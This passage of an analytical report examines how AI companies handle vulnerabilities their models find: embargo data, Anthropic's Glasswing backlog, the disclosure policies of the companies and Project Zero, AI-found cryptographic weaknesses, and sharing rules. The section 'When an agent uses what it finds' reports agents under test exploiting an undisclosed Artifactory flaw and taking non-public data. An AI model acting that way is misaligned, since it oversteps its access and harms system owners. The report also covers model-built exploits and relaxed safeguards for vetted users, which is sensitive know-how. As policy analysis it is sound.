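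Openwall's records for linux-distros show little sign of embargoes disappearing. Distributors received 91 embargoed reports from January to July 2026, compared with 44 in the same months of 2025. The median embargo was 6.7 days from January to October 2026, compared with 7.0 days from January to July 2025 (Openwall, 2025). Ten reports between June and October 2026 were about the Linux kernel itself, with embargoes of two to seven days. BIND's developers gave distributors about a day's notice, as they had in 2025. OpenStack sent more than 20 embargoed reports after Stanley first suggested giving up embargoes.

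These projects may have been acting consistently with their own arguments. The records don't show which flaws people found with AI, and the list often covers only the last stage, when a fix is ready and distributors are preparing to ship it. Bagnall's argument for simultaneous patching applies to that stage. The projects may have become less willing to develop fixes in secret while still wanting a few days to distribute them.

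The planned dates in Openwall's table also give a rough measure of how often such embargoes fail. Five of the 139 in 2026 ended clearly ahead of schedule: Dirty Frag, another Linux flaw a week later, an already public bug in a set of command-line tools, a break-in affecting a certificate authority, and PHP2Shell. The 139 embargoes lasted about 1,200 days in total, which works out to about 1.5 early endings per year of embargo. At that rate, 6% of 14-day embargoes and 31% of 90-day embargoes would end early.

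This counts only failures that somebody noticed, and the steady rate is again an assumption. Both Linux embargoes broke within four hours of the first message to distributors, which suggests that the danger had grown before the embargo began. For Dirty Frag, it had been growing since the first patch appeared on a public list. A few days' notice to distributors still seems worthwhile, but it would protect users better if it started before the patch became public.

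## AI companies as holders of unpatched vulnerabilities

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had a list of 4,458 vulnerabilities that it had reported to open-source projects and that, as far as it knew, nobody had fixed. By comparison, the intruder who read Mozilla's restricted bug reports found ten severe flaws that could still be exploited in an up-to-date browser. Many of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's list are probably minor and some may be false alarms, but they affect hundreds of projects. Open-source code is public, so a company can download it, run a model over it and build a private list of vulnerabilities in software that other people maintain, without anyone's permission.

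### From candidate to patch

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from general release. Anthropic (2026) announced that day that the model had turned up high-severity vulnerabilities by the thousand, and that no major web browser or operating system was free of them. The partners scan their own software, and Anthropic scans open-source projects.

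The model first produces candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines as distinct crashes or vulnerability hypotheses. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, judges its severity and, if it is real, writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them.

Anthropic publishes totals for each stage on a dashboard. The table combines the dashboard's November figures with figures from Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from a copy of the May dashboard in Lang. The middle column is VulnCheck's count from about five months into the programme.

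| | 22 May 2026 | About September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 | No figure | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | No figure | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 | 629 |

The May figures for reviewed and confirmed findings cover only candidates that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers agreed with that rating for 62% of them, so the model often rated severity too high.

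By November, reviewers had confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked. That rate counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. It may be lower for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. About 28,000 candidates had neither gone to a reviewer nor straight to a maintainer. If only half of them are real, Anthropic holds some 14,000 more vulnerabilities that the maintainers don't know about. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers, and Anthropic attributes at least part of the gap to a lack of capacity.

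Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers patched about three, so the list of reported but unpatched flaws grew by about 18 a day. The true number of patches is probably somewhat higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

Schneier (2026) criticized the low number of patches early on. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called it "weird" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, its count missed quiet fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The deadline no longer explains much, because the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were all more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 967 would have remained unpatched,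 less any that Anthropic later withdrew or merged as duplicates. Either maintainers can't keep up, or they don't think many of the reports are worth acting on.

Anthropic also wrote in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that had already been patched, and the scanning had begun a few months earlier at most, so the average would include few slow fixes.

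VulnCheck's headline figure, that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the findings, is unfairly low because most of the findings were candidates that nobody had sent to a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws they knew about.

The dashboard excludes vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners find in their own software. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. These vulnerabilities are easier to handle because a company that finds a flaw in its own code can start fixing it the same day, without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

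### Recording a finding without revealing it

Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes, which partly answers the complaint that outsiders must take its word for the findings. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Anyone with the same document gets the same string, but nobody can work back from the string to the document. Anthropic writes up each finding, with the project's name, the location of the fault and the steps to reproduce it, and at first publishes only the hash. When it later releases the write-up, readers can calculate the hash and check that it matches.

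Suppose Claude had found the fault in Framelet, the invented image library. Before Anthropic contacted the developer, the ledger would show a hash and a date. After the report went out, it would also show the date of discovery and how serious Claude and the reviewing firm thought the flaw was. Framelet's name and the type of flaw would appear only when the disclosure period ended. An attacker couldn't test a guess like "Framelet, false width" against the hash, because every word of the write-up would have to match.

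The ledger never removes a hash, which makes it hard for Anthropic to drop an embarrassing entry quietly and allowed VulnCheck to count 245 withdrawn findings. A withdrawal doesn't always mean the finding was wrong, because editing a write-up also produces a new hash and a new entry.

The ledger's dates are less reliable, because the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Anyone who wants to prove when Anthropic knew about a flaw therefore needs a dated copy of the ledger. The ledger also had only 7,349 entries in November, less than a fifth of the number of candidates.

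Project Zero reveals more at the start, publishing the vendor, the product and the date soon after it reports a vulnerability. An attacker learns almost nothing from this about a browser or phone operating system that gets new reports every week. For a small library like Framelet, it could be a useful hint, like the tip that led Chainguard to a PHP2Shell flaw. Anthropic's approach seems better for the small projects it often reports to, although it gives no warning to the companies that build those projects into their products.

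### Who may use the models

Glasswing started with large companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, along with the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

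Confidentiality agreements at first covered the partners' findings. Tech Brew reports that the partners had asked for these agreements and that Anthropic later loosened them. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes pressure from financial regulators, most of them outside the programme, who wanted to know what the partners had found. A bank that runs the same software as a Glasswing partner has an equally good reason to want that information, but each additional organisation that receives it increases the risk of a leak.

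Individual security professionals have a separate route through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program removes some of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with attacks, and in October Anthropic opened its most powerful models to more of these vetted users, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams. At this level, its general models refuse fewer requests, so they are more useful for sorting reports and checking patches. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with a paid account, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red, which PHP's security team uses, adds models built for security work and allows users to develop exploits. Only approved organisations can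 apply for Red, and they need further approval to use the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

Users at both levels may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's overview has no rule about where users may keep the vulnerabilities that the model finds. Approval also doesn't include zero data retention, so a team that uses Daybreak to read embargoed reports has to arrange that separately.

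Google's Big Sleep started as an in-house system. Google DeepMind and Project Zero announced it in 2024, after it found a flaw in code for the database software SQLite that had not yet reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that a human expert checked reports before they went out.

Limiting access gives defenders more time, but perhaps not much. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that happens, a thief will have less reason to break into Anthropic's tracker, because a similar model will find many of the same flaws. The tracker would still save the thief the work of searching for flaws and sorting real ones from false ones.

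### Who checks a finding before the maintainer gets it

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each reported finding. According to the dashboard, however, 3,225 (63%) of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November went directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check. In May, Anthropic said it sent unchecked reports because maintainers had asked for them. The dashboard now lists such requests as only one of the reasons for reporting directly.

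Anthropic also discovered in the autumn that many of its reports duplicated its own earlier findings, so it lowered three of its totals in November. Some maintainers had presumably spent time working out that two Anthropic reports described the same bug.

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI started in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, involves more human work on each report. Projects apply to join, and engineers begin by asking the maintainers what help they want. OpenAI says Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue in the first round before a maintainer saw it. The engineers removed duplicates, reassessed severity and wrote many of the patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to handle disclosure.

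Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company filed 64 proposed changes and 51 public issues across 19 projects in the first week. Within hours, maintainers of the networking library aiohttp fixed all eight problems the company had reported to them. According to the programme's website, the total had reached 2,055 issues in 72 codebases by November. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them (23%), about twice the share of Anthropic's reports that they had fixed.

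The engineers probably account for some of that difference. But projects that apply for help are more likely to have time for it, and "issues" may include bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. Even with this much help, 1,376 of the issues (67%) had no patch yet.

Trail of Bits also publishes comments from maintainers, who call the reports far better than the usual AI-generated ones. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they show the programme at its best. One maintainer praises the findings and adds, "It will take us a while to get through them all."

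Every reviewer who receives embargoed information is another possible source of a leak. If Anthropic divided its findings equally among the six firms and let each see only its own share, a break-in at one firm would expose about a sixth of the findings. OpenAI's partners in Patch the Planet include HackerOne and Calif, whose video of its PHP2Shell exploit became public early. Sending maintainers unchecked reports would be a poor way to avoid this risk, because they have less time to check them.

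A company that confirms flaws by building attacks then holds those attacks, which are more dangerous than a list of flaws. For the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5-Cyber automatically produced 24 exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of a machine, and eight demonstrations that leak information useful for further attacks. Anyone who stole these exploits could skip the step at which agents usually failed in the ExploitGym tests.

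### The disclosure policies compared

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said that coordinated disclosure would become a necessary practice as AI systems grew more capable. The table uses the September version of OpenAI's policy, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), and Anthropic's rules for reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
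|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for high or critical severity, 45 for the rest | No fixed deadline; usually waits for consent | 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 |
| Extension | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; longer for some hard cases | Not needed | Rare exceptions only |
| Human check | Generally, with many exceptions so far | A security engineer reviews every report | Reports only flaws with a demonstrated security impact |
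| Limit on volume | Tries to agree on a pace before sending many | None stated | None stated |
| No answer | Tries an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish or inform a body such as CISA | Publishes at the deadline |

Anthropic cites rediscovery as a reason for its shorter deadlines but doesn't say how often it happens. One of OpenAI's findings offers some indirect support for that reason. During a safety evaluation, GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla patched two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. OpenAI says the patch prompted five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. If they withdrew because they had planned to use the same flaw, several groups already knew about it. The update may also have fixed other flaws that the teams needed, so there could have been fewer than five rediscoveries.

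OpenAI's policy gives maintainers the most control but sets no date by which users will hear about a flaw. A maintainer who keeps promising a fix could keep the flaw secret for a long time, unless OpenAI decides that the maintainer isn't acting diligently enough. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software itself and alerts its own teams if it does. A company that finds flaws in bulk therefore gets early warnings that other users of the software don't.

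Anthropic's policy sets a deadline of 30 days for a serious flaw and 45 days for a lesser one. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who needs more time has a reason to call the flaw moderate. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines, arguing that it affects how much harm a flaw does to users but not how likely attackers are to find it. Early ratings can also be wrong, as when F5 first thought the BIG-IP flaw could only cause an outage.

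Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about when to publish the full technical details once a patch exists. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days so that users have time to update, while Project Zero has just dropped a similar wait. Anthropic's delay may still slow down less capable attackers, but anyone with a good model and access to the patch can probably work out the details without waiting.

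The shorter deadlines may not apply to many of Anthropic's reports, because they exclude findings that no human has reviewed. These include findings from OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects whose maintainers sign up for it. Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). If the exclusion also covered the direct reports, and these remained the same share of Anthropic's reports, most of its reports would have no stated deadline.

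Anthropic did not strictly enforce the old deadline either. In November, it gave maintainers with overdue high- and critical-severity reports another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on the dashboard, in line with the policy that starts on 1 January 2027. Those publications will show how Anthropic handles serious flaws that still have no patch.

### Maintainers' objections, and findings that wait their turn

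Anthropic reported that several maintainers told it in the spring that they were severely short of time, and that some asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. In response, it agrees on a pace with a project before sending a large batch of reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. Both companies also offer maintainers free use of their models, which helps with the work but also leads more projects to share embargoed reports with an AI company.

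Suppose Claude finds 20 serious flaws in Framelet, whose developer can fix one every three days. If Anthropic reports them all at once, the developer will have fixed ten by the 30-day deadline, and Anthropic will publish the other ten before they are fixed unless it grants more time. Under the old 90-day deadline, the developer would have fixed all 20 by day 60, a month before the deadline.

If Anthropic instead sends one report every three days, the developer meets every deadline easily but still finishes on day 60, so users are exposed for just as long. Anthropic holds the last flaw for 57 days with no deadline, because the deadline is counted from the date of the report. The backlog is now in Anthropic's tracker rather than the project's, so the developer can't see it.

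Slowing down the reports still avoids publishing unfixed flaws, and a developer with one report at a time is less likely to make hurried mistakes. But the company should tell the developer how many findings are waiting and how serious they seem, so that they can deal with the worst first. The developer might also use the number to ask for help. Anthropic's ledger doesn't give developers this information, because an entry doesn't name the project until the disclosure period ends.

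The vendors that Project Zero consulted before changing its policy also worried that an immediate cut to 30 days would make unfixed flaws public while companies were still improving how they release patches. They feared that companies might fix Project Zero's reports before more dangerous ones from other people, or that some might decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit, so Project Zero will take until January 2028 to reach 30 days.

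Anthropic will make the same change for serious flaws in one step, about six weeks after announcing it. Many of its reports go to volunteers, who will often find it harder to adapt than a large vendor. A maintainer who returns from a three-week holiday could find that Anthropic has already contacted an outside coordinator and that nine days are left. The 14-day extension would help if the maintainer starts work at once and knows to ask for it.

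Silvanovich's workload shows why the companies want simple rules. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to argue with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. A fixed publication date avoids the argument, and it works for Project Zero because the team holds its reports to a high standard. Silvanovich thinks vendors can reasonably treat low-quality reports differently, and a company that sends thousands of unchecked findings has a weaker claim to a strict deadline.

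### When an agent uses what it finds

All these policies start when a person at the company learns of a flaw, but the agent that finds it could act on it before then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test found and used an undisclosed vulnerability in Artifactory, a product that companies use to store software packages, before it was reported to the product's maker. In other published incidents, agents took data that was not public. A company that uses agents to search for vulnerabilities therefore has to limit what those agents can access while they work.

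## Weaknesses in cryptography that no quick patch can fix

Nearly every flaw on Anthropic's list has a maintainer who could fix it by changing a program, but AI models have also begun to find weaknesses that nobody can fix by correcting a line of code. These weaknesses are in cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that programs use to encrypt data or to sign it as proof of who sent it.

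Suppose Framelet, the invented image library, signs its releases with a standard algorithm so users can tell real releases from fake ones, and somebody finds a practical way to forge the signatures. Framelet and every other product that uses the algorithm are exposed, even though their code follows the published standard exactly. The only lasting fix is to switch to another algorithm. Framelet's developer can't do that alone, because a phone that supports only the old algorithm would reject a release signed with the new one. Everyone has to add the new algorithm before anyone can drop the old one, and no single maintainer can set the date for the switch.

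Changing algorithms also comes too late to protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in a December release that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Signatures are at less risk, because a forger has to act while people still accept the old algorithm.

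A large change of algorithms was already under way for another reason. A big enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families behind most of today's web encryption. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first replacements in 2024, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the last government deadlines for switching fall in 2035. By comparison, PHP's developers needed ten weeks to fix PHP2Shell, which was slow for a software repair.

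### HAWK

HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview had developed the attack with one researcher, using about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of model use.

Halving an algorithm's strength cuts the work of an attack by far more than half, because cryptographers measure strength in bits. An algorithm with 128 bits of strength should take about 2^128 steps to break, while one with 64 bits should take about 2^64. A cluster that performed ten trillion steps a second would finish 2^64 steps in about three weeks, but would need about a billion billion years for 2^128.

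Outsiders could easily check the attack on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code could watch it recover keys and sign messages. Anthropic's other result that day, a faster attack on a cut-down version of the AES cipher, was harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

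HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could do that because no production system was affected, as *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reported in eSecurity Planet. An embargo would have protected nobody and let other people keep working on a doomed design. Green, whom Willison quoted, thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, since the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

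### The December findings

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. They said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

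Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that NIST's new standards don't have them, but they didn't name any algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of discovery.

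| | HAWK | The December findings |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the algorithm | None in production | In use on the internet |
| What the finders published | The algorithm and the attack | That weaknesses exist |
| How outsiders can check | By running the attack | They can't |
| Who can remove the danger | The designers | Everyone who uses the algorithm |
| Time needed | One day | Until mid-2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI, longer for many others |

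Britain's cybersecurity agency provided the closest thing to an outside check. It confirmed an undisclosed discovery about cryptography in use and saw "no immediate threat", according to a Register report that Tsai quotes. The Record reported that the US had briefed the agency, which considered the discovery new and valid. This makes it unlikely that the AI companies exaggerated. But the agency is part of GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping service, so it isn't a neutral judge of what the public should hear.

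It is unclear how close anyone is to reading real encrypted traffic. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Even if a weakness cuts the computing power an attack needs by a factor of a million, the attack can still need far too much to be carried out.

Many people confused these findings with papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main new standards. The papers describe a quantum attack that, according to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, would need "computational resources of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to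 these papers.

### Hours until the first good guess

Valsorda (2026) guessed at the hidden algorithm in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the same day as the government's announcement. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code of the Go programming language, worked only from the government's advice. The NSA had asked operators to look for several kinds of unapproved algorithm, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. That includes P-256 and Curve25519, smaller curves that much of the internet relies on. Valsorda concluded that these 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would be little threat without a machine to run it.

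The list alone is weak evidence. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm in each family, so a missing one may still be safe. But according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Bruce Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. By 5 December, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was discussing how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true. Nobody with official knowledge has confirmed the guess, and the later rumours may partly repeat Valsorda's post.

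A larger curve could serve as a stopgap even if the same attack worked on both, because the attack could still take far more steps on the larger one. The best published general attack takes about 2^128 steps for P-256 and 2^192 for P-384. If a new method halved both exponents, as the attack on HAWK did, P-256 would take 2^64 steps and P-384 would take 2^96, about four billion times as many. The real attack may behave quite differently.

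Operators who can't yet switch to the new standards need to know which old algorithms to remove first. The NSA could hardly have told them honestly without indicating which ones are weak.

### What a vague warning is worth

The December warning was useful to administrators because the advice for every old algorithm is to replace it with a post-quantum one. A warning that "some software library has a serious flaw" would be useless to them. The December warning also led organizations to act sooner. Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms.

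Keeping the name secret still hurts organisations that need years to switch. They have to choose a stopgap, and the public advice about RSA is inconsistent. The government had briefed Cloudflare, whose chief executive told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Soghoian, an independent security expert, worries that frightened organisations will rush the switch and take down important systems.

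The warning also helps attackers, and a hypothetical example shows how much. Before the announcement, a foreign laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that a useful attack exists in one of four families of algorithms, with each family equally likely. It can search only one family, and if an attack exists there, it has a 30% chance of finding it.

| What the laboratory knows | Chance that its search succeeds |
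|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% |
| That an attack exists | 7.5% |
| Which family it affects | 30% |

In this example, learning that the attack exists raises the chance of success 20-fold, and then learning where it is raises the chance only another fourfold. A laboratory that wouldn't have started a search with a 0.4% chance of success might well start one with a 7.5% chance. The companies also revealed that two teams had succeeded separately using AI models, which suggests that a third team with a similar model could too.

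The software cases partly support this, since a rough description was enough for an agent to find the cohttp flaw. Finding new mathematics is usually harder than finding a mistake in known code, though the attack on HAWK took 60 hours of work. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that applied to this research too, a Chinese laboratory could find by January a weakness that Anthropic knew about in October, months before Anthropic finishes protecting its own systems.

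Staying silent was not realistic, because thousands of organisations can't change their encryption without being told to, and the secret was already getting out. On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the report, which named the problems that RSA and elliptic curves depend on.

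The government's third option was to name the algorithm but withhold the method. Before Valsorda's post, naming the algorithm would have given attackers a real shortcut. Now it would mostly help defenders, if Valsorda's guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the government's silence still hides the real weakness, but it also leaves defenders working on the wrong algorithm.

The companies could at least have published a hash of each cryptographic result, as Anthropic already does for its software findings. A hash would give an attacker nothing useful, but once the details are public, it would let outsiders confirm that the companies had the result by the date they published the hash.

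### Whether to stop looking

On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted a small team in close contact with it to do any further work. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google had paused too and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA is also considering security clearances for such researchers, limits on what customers can do with the models, and a "first look" at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had paused, and the companies didn't mention a pause in their joint statement.

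The first argument for restriction is the risk of theft. A cryptographic attack may fit in a few pages, and a rival who has read them will keep the knowledge. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei, who notes that the companies oversee their own security. A later discovery would also give people more time to replace the old algorithms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that the government should decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

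Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time but objects to slowing the research. People trust an algorithm because it has survived many attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and failed. Industry figures and independent experts also told Geller that controls would harm national security (*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, 2026).

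A pause of a few weeks to secure the results seems reasonable. A long pause is much harder to defend, because it helps only until somebody else catches up. According to one source, the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and the company's lead may be only three months.

The greater danger is that researchers stop testing the replacements. OpenAI's warning to its staff also covered lattice problems, on which the main new standards depend. If researchers stop using the best models to look for weaknesses there while the internet rushes to adopt those standards, a serious weakness might be found only after the switch, and everyone would have to switch again. HAWK's weakness was found early enough to avoid this. A narrower restriction could cover attacks on the old algorithms, which people already have to replace, and leave researchers free to attack the new ones. It would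 be hard to enforce, since some methods probably work on both.

Developers can also prepare for the failure of an algorithm they chose. A hybrid system uses an old and a new algorithm together, so an attacker has to break both. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, stresses the ability to swap algorithms easily, which would speed up the next replacement whichever algorithm fails.

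### Whom to tell first

A researcher who finds Framelet's false-width fault can tell its developer, who can fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI went to the government because an algorithm has no such developer. According to VandeHei, they told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with AI companies to test their models.

There are good reasons to include the NSA on that list, because it advises the operators of classified systems and has people who can judge the mathematics. But the same finding would help it read other countries' messages, and it benefits the longer those countries don't know. There is no public evidence that it used these findings that way. It urged everyone to move to stronger encryption, sooner than the companies had expected, as a defender would.

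The NSA's past makes people reluctant to trust it. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recalls that the agency once put a backdoor, a hidden way in, into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency knew of the elliptic-curve weakness by 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its approved list, and that it warned the public only once AI models could find the weakness. Dropping P-256 fits that theory, but it also fits ordinary caution about secrets that must last for decades. Only people with access to classified information could settle the question.

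Requiring American AI companies to show the NSA their cryptographic findings first would make the conflict permanent. Microsoft stopped sending working attack code to companies that must report vulnerabilities to the Chinese government, whether or not those companies had leaked anything. A European company could apply the same reasoning to an American AI company under such a requirement. One of Reuters' sources also said that some cryptographers from outside the US might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

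Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking for the government instead of the NSA. NIST seems the right choice because it sets the civilian standards and has no eavesdropping to protect. It should hear of such a finding no later than the NSA does. NIST's statement of 3 December expressed confidence in the new standards, but Soghoian reads it as addressing only Anthropic's published research. The public therefore can't tell whether NIST's experts have examined the secret findings.

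Giving a few outside cryptographers access would increase the risk of a leak, but they could tell the public how serious a weakness is without revealing the method. They could also press for a deadline for naming the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced one. PHP's developers also had no deadline for the memory problem they noticed in 2024, and they left it unfixed until outsiders brought them a working attack.

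## Written rules on who may read an unpatched vulnerability

Anthropic and OpenAI largely had to decide for themselves whom to tell about a weak algorithm. Those who receive details of ordinary software flaws usually have written rules to follow, but most of those rules assume that the recipients are people.

An engineer at a Linux distribution receives the embargoed fix for Framelet, the invented image library. The distribution ships an older version of Framelet with slightly different code, so the engineer asks a cloud coding agent to adapt the fix. Whether giving the agent the fix breaks a promise depends on how the engineer received it. It might have come through linux-distros, the distributors' private mailing list, through a draft advisory on GitHub, or in an email with a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which sets how widely recipients may share the contents. If attackers are already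 using the flaw, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also require the engineer's employer to report it.

| | linux-distros | TLP:AMBER label | GitHub draft advisory | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive it? | Vetted distributors | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Administrators, security managers and invited collaborators | National response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
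| For what purpose? | Fixing the flaw for users | Whatever makes it necessary to know | GitHub sets no limit | Responding to attacks |
| For how long? | At most 14 days | Until the sender changes the label | Until the maintainers publish | No set period |
| May they pass it on? | Only to teammates who need it and accept the same terms | Yes, within the same limits | Administrators can invite others | Yes, to other national teams, sometimes after a delay |
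| Does an outside AI service count as a recipient? | Yes, on a plain reading | Probably, but custom is unclear | Not addressed | Not addressed |

### The linux-distros list

The list has 20 member distributions, which accept the terms set out in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. To join, a distribution needs users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in the public oss-security list, must vouch for at least one of the people joining. Members discuss each application in public.

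Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare extreme cases, to protect the distribution's own most essential servers. They may not share the information, or even hint at it, except with teammates who are needed for that work and have already agreed to the same terms. Only the reporter can approve wider sharing.

These terms make it hard to use a cloud AI service without breaking them. An agent may well help with the fix, but it can't agree to the terms, and the company that runs it isn't part of the distribution's team. Members aren't allowed to tell even the rest of their own organisation about the vulnerability. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have teams on the list and sell access to AI models. An engineer on one of those teams could break the rules by using the employer's own AI service, if staff outside the team can read what the engineer sends it.

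The list's rules are just as strict for other outsiders who help. Anyone who asks MITRE, which runs the CVE system, for a CVE ID before publication should tell it only what it needs to assign one. The list server also encrypts each message separately to every subscriber's key, so the companies that host members' email can see little more than the sender and subject line.

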